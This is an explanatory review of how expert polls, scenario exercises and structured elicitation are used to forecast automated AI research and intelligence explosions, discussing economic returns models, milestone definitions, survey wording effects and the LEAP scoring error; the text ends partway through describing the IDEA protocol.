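# Using scenario exercises and expert forecasts to study recursive self-improvement and automated AI research

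## What is being forecast, and why experts are asked

Researchers use expert forecasts and scenario exercises to study events that nobody can yet measure, including the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will take over the work of building better AI systems. AI already writes most of the code inside the companies that develop it. Some researchers expect this automation to end in a runaway acceleration, with years of progress happening in months. Others expect a speed-up that soon runs into limits, or see the automation as little more than an extension of ordinary software tools. Companies and governments have to plan before anyone knows who is right, so they ask experts for probabilities, study written scenarios and rehearse their decisions in role-play.

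### Automation, self-improvement and explosion

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of developing AI, including coding, running experiments, analysing results and choosing what to try next. Some of this work is already automated. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development (R&D) work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was much lower, but it rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

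Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a stronger notion, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build still better ones, with little or no human work. Not everyone uses the term this way. In a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers observe that some commentators apply it to any feedback from AI to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback that produces faster-than-exponential growth, or for a process that runs without people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost everything and the gains quickly fizzle out. Two forecasters can therefore give very different probabilities for "RSI by 2030" while expecting the same future.

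Automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an explosion would then "unquestionably" follow.

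Recent economic models do not support the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it may not, even when AI can do all of AI research. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, progress jumps and then fades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical study of the feedback, finds that rapid progress can occur without any self-amplification, for instance because research was already very productive, so a fast year at an AI company does not prove that an explosion has begun. It also finds that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible.

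### The feedback loop and its frictions

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces even better AI systems. Older technologies also helped improve themselves, as when better chips ran better chip-design tools, but people still did most of the work. In this loop, AI systems would do a growing share of it. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, meaning algorithms, data and training methods, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first.

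Automated AI researchers could greatly outnumber the thousands of human researchers that the leading companies currently employ. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would match the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's do.

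Chan and colleagues name four frictions that work against the loop. One is diminishing returns. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers, because they solve the easier problems first. Extra researchers also duplicate one another's work.

Another constraint is compute, or computing power. Researchers have to run experiments to learn whether an idea works, and they may learn little about the largest models from small, cheap ones. Millions of AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting to use them. Chan and colleagues group training data with compute. The supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present pace beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by letting models learn from their own attempts, which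 a computer can check. It is unclear how far that approach extends to fields such as biology, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

Some research tasks may also resist automation and delay the rest. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) stresses that AI has improved most on problems with automatically checkable answers, which much of research lacks. His main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Experimenters gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading conference, and those researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at taking feedback and at abandoning approaches that had plainly failed. This is good evidence of a weakness in that summer's models, but not of how long it will last.

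The last friction is time, because training a leading model can take three months or more, however fast the researchers work. Ord calls the time taken by one cycle of self-improvement the generation time, and shows that capabilities cannot grow towards infinity at a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly giving a finished model further training, though nobody knows how much progress this allows.

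### The returns parameter

In most models, whether the loop outruns diminishing returns depends on one number, r, the returns to research effort. Doubling a field's research effort multiplies the efficiency of its software by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Suppose AI does all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer than the last until progress fades.

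The equation behind this is dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is software quality and E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort adds at a given moment, and β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, meaning that r = λ/β is above 1.

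Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculated that, with r at the average for the three fields, each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is now after about a year and a half.

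This calculation leaves out every bottleneck except diminishing returns, and its inputs are uncertain. The 90% interval for r is 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, but 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7 for the other two fields, both of which include values at which progress fades. Counts of papers miss ideas that a field borrows from neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly in the years the data cover, and it may have produced some of the gains that the estimates credit to better software, in which case the true r is lower.

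Ho and Whitfill also considered compute, which they estimate accounts for about two-thirds of the contribution to research. If the stock of chips stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, the effective value of r falls to a third of its previous value, and even the estimate of 1.9 drops to roughly 0.6. The same historical data can therefore support a forecast of explosive progress or of slowing progress, depending on the assumed role of compute in experiments.

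### Why data alone do not settle the matter

Nobody has observed a field automate its own research. Economists developed the equation above for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation breaks down at that extreme because it predicts that unlimited researchers would produce unlimited progress almost immediately, when they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

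A few companies hold much of the evidence that could help, and they use their newest systems internally before releasing them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025 and concluded that public knowledge depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. METR had close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

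Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any more people or chips, but missing data left their estimate uncertain. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that a one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% for progress to be self-sustaining, and that the actual figure is about 9%. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining and don't forecast when it might become so. The 9% comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, a gain that Cunningham and colleagues spread over the 16 points by which models had improved. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has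 been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the current gain. Data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research would help to narrow the estimate, but they could find none that was public.

More data would not necessarily bring agreement. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted 2014 to 2024 data from four leading AI companies to two versions of an economic model to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. The two versions gave divergent results. Chan and colleagues note that if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, but that nobody has established whether experiments have to grow this way. CSET reports that experts' forecasts also rest on different assumptions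 about how AI research works, so new figures on automation may not change either side's view.

Forecasters have to judge questions that no available formula answers, such as how soon AI will acquire research judgement or whether small experiments will be enough. People who build and study these systems are worth asking because they have relevant experience, some of which they cannot publish. However, some of them work for companies with a stake in the answer.

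### What a poll, a scenario and an exercise can answer

In a poll, people estimate how likely an event is and when it might happen. In METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029. Superforecasters are people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, usually without special knowledge of the subject. Effective compute is a measure of AI progress that combines more computing power with better algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. A planner can weigh such numbers against other risks, and anyone can check them once the date has passed. But the numbers give little information about how the acceleration would happen, and two people who both answer 20% may be thinking of quite different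 events.

A scenario is a written account of how the future might unfold, in which each event leads to the next. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) summarises one example, AI 2027, in which AI systems improve themselves recursively until they reach superintelligence within a few years. Scenario writers have to decide which obstacles are overcome and in what order, so a reader can object to a particular step. However, each added event makes the whole story less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing.

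Tabletop exercises explore what people would do in a given scenario. Participants play company leaders, ministers or foreign governments and make decisions as events unfold. Such decisions could matter as much as r. Cunningham and colleagues point out that political and social barriers could stop an acceleration that was technically possible. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, because a real one would move faster than normal policymaking. An exercise is a poor source of probabilities, however, because one group's choices cannot show how often real leaders would make the same ones.

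Organisers can use scenario exercises and expert polls together. An exercise needs a scenario to start from, and organisers can poll experts on how likely that scenario is. When players do something that nobody expected, organisers can use the next poll to ask experts how likely it is.

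## Wording questions so that the answers mean something

A forecasting question is answerable if people who disagree about AI would agree on how it turned out once its date has passed. It needs a defined event, a date, resolution criteria (rules fixed in advance for deciding the outcome) and a judge to apply them. Questions about automated AI research often lack at least one of these.

### Narrow questions and broad ones

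AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) asked respondents to predict the best normalised score that AI would achieve by 31 December 2025 on the original seven tasks of RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning problems. The question specifies a numerical measure and an exact deadline, and AI Digest undertook to settle the forecasts at the end of the year. The word "original" also matters, because if a test's makers add or replace tasks, forecasts may be scored against a different test from the one respondents had in mind.

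The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute polls every month, ran into this difficulty when forecasting scores on a test of hard programming problems. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from a single quarter of 2025. Because the test's problems keep changing, whether AI reached the 2030 figure years early depends on which problems count.

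Planners usually want to know something broader than a test score, such as whether AI can do a whole job, but no published data series measures that. In spring 2026, LEAP tried to word one such question precisely, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system counts as AGI if it is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel itself judges whether AGI exists, and more than half its members must agree that it does.

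These thresholds prevent many disputes, but they are easy to lose in a summary. For example, a footnote in the same post defines "AGI timelines" as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

The result is also easy to misquote as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would agree before 2100, and a median year of 2050 if it does. Someone who gave exactly those answers would reach an overall probability of 50% later, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' median answers put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, so the 50% date falls between 2050 and 2065.

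### Milestones that sound alike

One common milestone for automated AI research is a system that can substitute for any remote research worker, meaning anyone whose research job needs only a computer and an internet connection. "Any" includes both new recruits who run experiments and senior scientists who decide which experiments are worth running. The phrase does not specify how much the system may cost or whether a company must actually use it to replace workers.

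The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, separates coding from what it calls research taste, the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as an AI that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher's taste, so it can automate all of AI R&D.

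The group has since reworded the first of these milestones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say that the leading company has an Automated Coder if it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company whose engineers still catch important mistakes, but which would sooner lose them than the AI that writes nearly all its code, has an Automated Coder by the newer description but not by the older one. The three forecasters' median dates for the milestone run from November 2027 to January 2030, assuming development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival would not prove the forecasts wrong if governments or companies had slowed development.

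The strictest-sounding of these terms, "no human involved", has a looser definition than its name implies. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a probability of at least 60% that "no-human-involved AI R&D" happens by the end of 2028. He uses the phrase to mean that an AI system is powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. A laboratory with such a system would meet this definition even if people were still doing some of its research.

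In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide AI research into execution, review and decision-making. They split decision-making into setting the direction and authorising consequential steps, such as an expensive training run. They count the handoff to AI as complete only when AI agents have both the capability and the authority to do all of this. They judge that companies have come close to handing over execution, while people still set the higher-level direction. In one Anthropic project, the agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was choosing the direction.

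Suppose a whole laboratory worked like that project, with AI writing the code, running the experiments and checking the results, and people only choosing what to investigate. Whether the laboratory had reached each milestone would depend partly on why people still made that choice.

| Milestone | People choose because AI would choose worse | People choose although AI would choose as well as the best of them |
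|---|---|---|
| Substitute for any remote research worker | Not reached | Reached |
| Automated Coder | Reached | Reached |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Not reached | Reached |
| "No-human-involved AI R&D" | Open to dispute | Reached by its definition, not by its name |
| Complete handoff | Not reached | Not reached |

The laboratory looks the same from outside in both columns. A judge could tell the two apart only with evidence about the AI's research taste, for example from projects where the company let the AI choose. Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies release such information voluntarily, sporadically and using their own metrics.

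Even a published figure can be read in two ways. Chan and colleagues describe the 26% of Anthropic's R&D work that AI leads as work done with only high-level human supervision, which could be true of a laboratory where people still set the direction. Pistillo and colleagues cite the same 26% as an early sign that companies are handing over decision-making. A question about automation should therefore specify which functions it covers, and whether it concerns what AI can do or what a company allows it to do.

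### The same survey, seventy years apart

Respondents may not read even careful definitions carefully. The best evidence comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which reports a survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents, chosen at random, forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labour"). Their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116.

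In all three waves of the survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every job were more than sixty years apart. The two dates should be nearly the same, because occupations consist largely of tasks and both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but the two questions also differed in other ways. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add in the preprint that some people may have thought of physical work only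 if they were asked about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instruction not to.

Readers can make that last mistake as easily as respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the 2116 estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but respondents had been told to ignore deployment. The review may still be right about what respondents had in mind.

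A second experiment inside the survey varied only the form of the answer. Half the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said, for each, how many years it would take for AI to have that chance of reaching the milestone. The other half were given three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. Someone with a settled view should give the same forecast either way. For machine intelligence at every task, respondents given probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, in about 2040, while those given periods put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

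The published 2047 forecast weights these two groups equally because nobody knows which form of the question gives the more accurate answer. The forecast also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then merge the curves, and both steps call for judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

Changes between survey waves are more informative than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word for word. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. A change of wording cannot explain that shift, since even the 2023 respondents who were asked about fixed years, and so gave later answers, expected machine intelligence sooner than the full 2022 sample had. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but respondents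 from the original two answered much like the rest.

Forecasts in the survey also varied greatly with the part of AI research a question described. In Grace and colleagues' results, AI would probably be able to fine-tune a language model without help by 2028. It would take 12 years from 2023 for AI to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 19 to be able to research and write a new one. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more respondents chose a computer or mathematical job than any other kind. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents skipped the question about when the occupation of AI researcher would become automatable more than any other normal question, though 90% of those who saw it answered.

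All these figures are still useful evidence of how wording affects answers, but they are a poor guide to what AI researchers now expect, because the respondents answered before AI agents did much research of any kind. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon", and the 2026 review treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one.

### Asking about an intelligence explosion

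AI Impacts also asked some respondents how likely it was that an argument for an intelligence explosion was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in 2016, 2022 and 2023 was about an even chance (41% to 60%).

A person can accept the argument as correct and still think an explosion improbable, because it begins with a condition that may never hold and concludes only that the loop "could" have this effect. The answers are therefore not a forecast of an even chance of an explosion, although one caption in the preprint presents them as the likelihood that technological progress becomes ten times faster within five years of high-level machine intelligence. The argument also concerns technological progress in general,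 whereas most of the models in the previous section concern progress in AI.

Two other questions come closer to forecasts. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence existed and estimated what would follow. The median probability that technological progress would speed up dramatically was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at every profession, the medians were 10% and 60%. Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously. These probabilities are also conditional on high-level machine intelligence, so nobody can score them until it arrives.

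### Scoring a forecast against other people's answers

A question about 2050 or 2100 resolves too late to show which experts deserve attention now. One way around this is to ask each person for both their own probability and a prediction of the other experts' average answer. Organisers can score that prediction as soon as the survey closes. They commonly use squared error, which penalises a miss of ten percentage points four times as heavily as a miss of five.

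The method gives people a reason to think hard about an event they may never see. If they expect their peers to weigh the evidence carefully, doing the same is a good way to predict their answers. People may also be more open about what their colleagues think than about their own unpopular opinions.

Scoring experts on how well they predict their peers' answers rewards agreement, even when the peers are wrong. An expert who knows something the others don't will predict their answers better by ignoring it, and if a whole field shares a mistake, the people who predict that mistake score best. Organisers therefore need to record each expert's own probability separately from their prediction about peers, and to score that probability against events when they can.

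In a variant of the method, forecasters predict what a panel will decide at a future date. The wait for an answer is no shorter, but the panel can settle questions that no data source can. LEAP used this variant to ask about the pace of AI progress up to 2030.

### How LEAP misreported its own question

LEAP's question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would do years of research in days or weeks, among other feats. Panellists predicted what percentage of the LEAP panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%.

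The panellists predicted that the rapid scenario would receive 23% of the votes. The Forecasting Research Institute's report, published in late 2025, presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario, while a footnote described it as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid". Both descriptions treat a predicted share of votes as a probability. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

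Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of the survey, spotted the mistake, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose someone believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel's most common verdict will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. The probability of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

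The share of votes is yet another quantity. Suppose the same person expects about 86% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise. LEAP scores answers to this question by squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, about 35%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case. The same belief can therefore lead to an answer of 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

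Few panellists probably worked this out. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and didn't end with a reminder of what panellists were supposed to estimate. One respondent, a superforecaster, later admitted misreading it. titotal argues that many others probably did too, since the Institute's own team had confused the three versions. Nobody can now tell how many panellists gave their own probability and how many predicted a vote.

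The Institute corrected all three places in the report where the claim appeared. The main passage now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of the Institute defended asking about the panel's choice, because people might still disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true, leaving no agreed answer for scoring a direct question. Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but pointed out that this was one of only a handful of questions, out of 18, that dealt with AI progress in general.

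Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves, which the correction could not address. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Bouchard thought this was so ambitious that presenting it as the low end might have pulled every answer upwards. The data cannot show whether it did, because panellists did not judge the slow scenario on its own.

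titotal suggests asking people directly how likely each scenario is, and then how likely the panel is to choose each one. A further question could ask what share of the panel would agree with the respondent if a given scenario came true. The direct answer records what the expert believes, and the others supply something to score. LEAP's 2026 question on AGI asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. That is at least the probability of a single event, though it still mixes what panellists believe about AI with how far they trust the panel.

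## Choosing the experts and drawing out their judgements

Different groups can give very different answers to the same question, even when it is well worded. In METR's pilot study, AI experts thought a threefold acceleration was more than twice as likely as superforecasters did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this gap to show how far informed people disagree. An organiser who polls only one group therefore partly determines the result by choosing that group.

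### Who counts as an expert

Forecasters normally earn trust by predicting similar events correctly, but nobody has a track record on an event that has never happened. Organisers therefore have to rely on people who know a related subject, some of whom benefit from a particular answer.

Researchers at the leading AI companies use the newest models before the public does and see which experiments fail. They also have the clearest financial interest, because their employers raise money on the expectation of rapid progress. Academics have less money at stake but less access to the newest systems. Economists know what limited growth after earlier inventions, but they usually don't know how a company trains a model. Specialist AI forecasters and policy researchers follow the evidence full-time, but many chose the work because they already thought the subject urgent, and some have published forecast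 dates they would be embarrassed to abandon.

Superforecasters have the best claim to a record of accurate forecasting. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were geopolitical, so a high score suggests skill in weighing evidence but not knowledge of machine learning. Superforecasters also have a stake in some questions about AI. In early 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment, the company that supplies the superforecasters, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's summary had made them sound too bullish about AI.

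Medical researchers also find that the people who know most about something new are often the ones who made it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes a motor neurone disease trial whose organisers consulted three specialists. All three had helped develop or study the technique being tested, and two had helped write the trial's funding application.

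Experts' ratings of their own expertise are a poor basis for choosing among them. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) warns that self-ratings reward overconfidence, and that women have tended to rate their own expertise lower than men do. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that more confident people are no more accurate on average. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that past accuracy is a better guide once forecasters have a long enough track record. On automated AI research, there is very little track record to use.

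*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* repeats the usual advice to consult a diverse group whose members can share information and question one another's reasoning. On this subject, the group needs diverse interests as well as diverse disciplines. Ten engineers from one company, for example, share an employer and have probably seen the same internal results.

### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

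The most detailed evidence on how opinion varies with employer comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

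That figure depends heavily on who took part. Seven participants came from a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops, including one on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants (snowball sampling) and contacts at MATS, a training programme in AI safety research that also funded the study. All three routes favour people already interested in the subject. Snowball sampling also tends to stay within one social circle, though Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking for people who might disagree.

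The other 157 people invited did not take part, and those who thought the idea silly may have been the most likely to decline. The twenty who were worried make up 80% of the people interviewed but only 11% of the people invited. The true share among the researchers on the original list could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

The wording of the interview questions may also have shaped the answers. Interviewers asked whether participants saw any risks arising from automated AI research, or ways it might significantly amplify other risks. The most common concern, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify other risks, which the question had already suggested. Many participants might have raised this concern unprompted.

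To count the views expressed in interviews, researchers label each passage by the view it expresses, a process called coding. Field devised the labels alone, and nobody else labelled the transcripts independently, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree. For the charts that compare affiliations, the team had Anthropic's model Claude read the anonymised transcripts one at a time and classify each person's position, with an option for unclear cases.

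A model applies the same instructions to every transcript, which is an advantage over a tired human reader. But the example prompt Field and colleagues published for Claude included the type of organisation each person worked for. If Claude associates academics with scepticism, it may have classified their ambiguous answers as sceptical, exaggerating the difference the charts were meant to show. Withholding the affiliations would have removed this risk.

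Such counts can vary considerably with how the answers are interpreted. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies increasingly to reserve their best research models for internal use. In the chart on the same subject, only half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected this, and another six gave mixed answers. Open-ended answers can support both readings, whereas a poll with fixed answers would have left less room for interpretation.

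### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Field and colleagues found that researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from current methods to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The comparison covers seven company researchers and nine academics, five of whom were PhD students, so seniority may explain part of the difference. But the groups' accounts of working life also differed. Everyone at a leading company reported regular internal discussions of the subject, whereas one PhD student said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

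In a follow-up essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) reports three explanations from participants. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies. Once there, they see progress exceed predictions. The companies also have investors to impress, which gives them reason to exaggerate.

Outsiders should move towards the company researchers' view if those researchers are more confident because they have seen more, but should discount it if the companies recruit believers or encourage hype. The interviews cannot separate these explanations, because each person spoke only once. Interviewing the same people before and after they changed employer would help.

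The follow-up also reports that 16 of the 25 expressed doubt, at some point, that AI's contributions to AI research would be self-reinforcing. Since 20 considered automated AI research a severe risk, at least 11 people must have done both. A person can worry about an outcome without thinking it likely, so the 20 cannot all be counted as expecting an intelligence explosion.

According to Field, by August 2026 AI had passed some of the milestones that interviewees had suggested watching. AI systems had matched top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An "AI Scientist" from the company Sakana had produced peer-reviewed workshop papers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had built a set-up in which an AI agent repeatedly changes a training program, trains a model and decides whether to keep the change.

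The olympiad is a weak example, because one participant had already cited that result during the interviews. Some other suggestions were much harder to meet. One PhD student wanted to see AI propose a new approach to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training, and show that it works on a large model. Field does not list that among the milestones AI has passed. The interviewers had often asked participants what evidence would change their minds, so a second round with the same 25 people could show whether such evidence had changed them.

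### Smaller interview studies and a workshop

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports conversations with eight researchers. Owen held them for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, with funding from the UK AI Safety Institute. Two participants expected that within five years AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of their work. Two others expected only a modest effect, and the remaining four fell in between. One of the eight called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

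All eight agreed, however, that engineering tasks such as coding and debugging would drive automation, and disagreed mainly about when. Eight people are far too few to estimate how common each view is, but enough to show what experts disagree about and therefore what a larger survey should ask. The two optimists have been closer on coding so far, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code and their forecast has more than two years left.

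Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) is based on only five interviews, all with current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that a company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which amounts to 900 times as much mental labour. The five thought that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, and most saw the time needed to run experiments as the main limit. The interviewers recruited all five through their own professional networks and say that the answers best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress over the next decade. Readers can therefore tell that the estimates may lean high.

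*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-door workshop that CSET held over a day and a half in July 2025 for AI company staff, officials, academics and people from civil society. Participants with strong opinions were split between those who expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people and those who expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

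Participants often talked past each other because both camps could explain the same evidence. Models at the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. The slower camp could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the faster camp could blame a fault in the software tools that would soon be fixed. When AI automated another research task, the faster camp could see a feedback loop gaining strength. The slower camp could answer that developers were automating the tasks easiest to describe and check, and would soon run out of them. A poll would have recorded the two camps' probabilities but not these reasons.

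Toner and colleagues do not say how many participants held each view. They report broad agreement that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it, but people who think one is impossible are unlikely to spend a day and a half discussing it.

### From private estimates to a group judgement

Interviews and workshops bring out experts' reasons but seldom produce comparable numbers. Structured expert elicitation collects numerical judgements from a chosen panel using a fixed, documented procedure. One such procedure is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to risks from AI. Suppose a panel is using the protocol to estimate how many times faster AI will make research at a leading company in 2028.

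First, each expert receives the same background material, makes an estimate alone and writes down the reasons for it. Working alone prevents anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards the first number they hear. It also prevents the most senior person from setting the range that everyone else considers reasonable.

The question has four parts. Experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best estimate, and finally their confidence that the true value lies within the range. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how they might be wrong before they commit to a best estimate.

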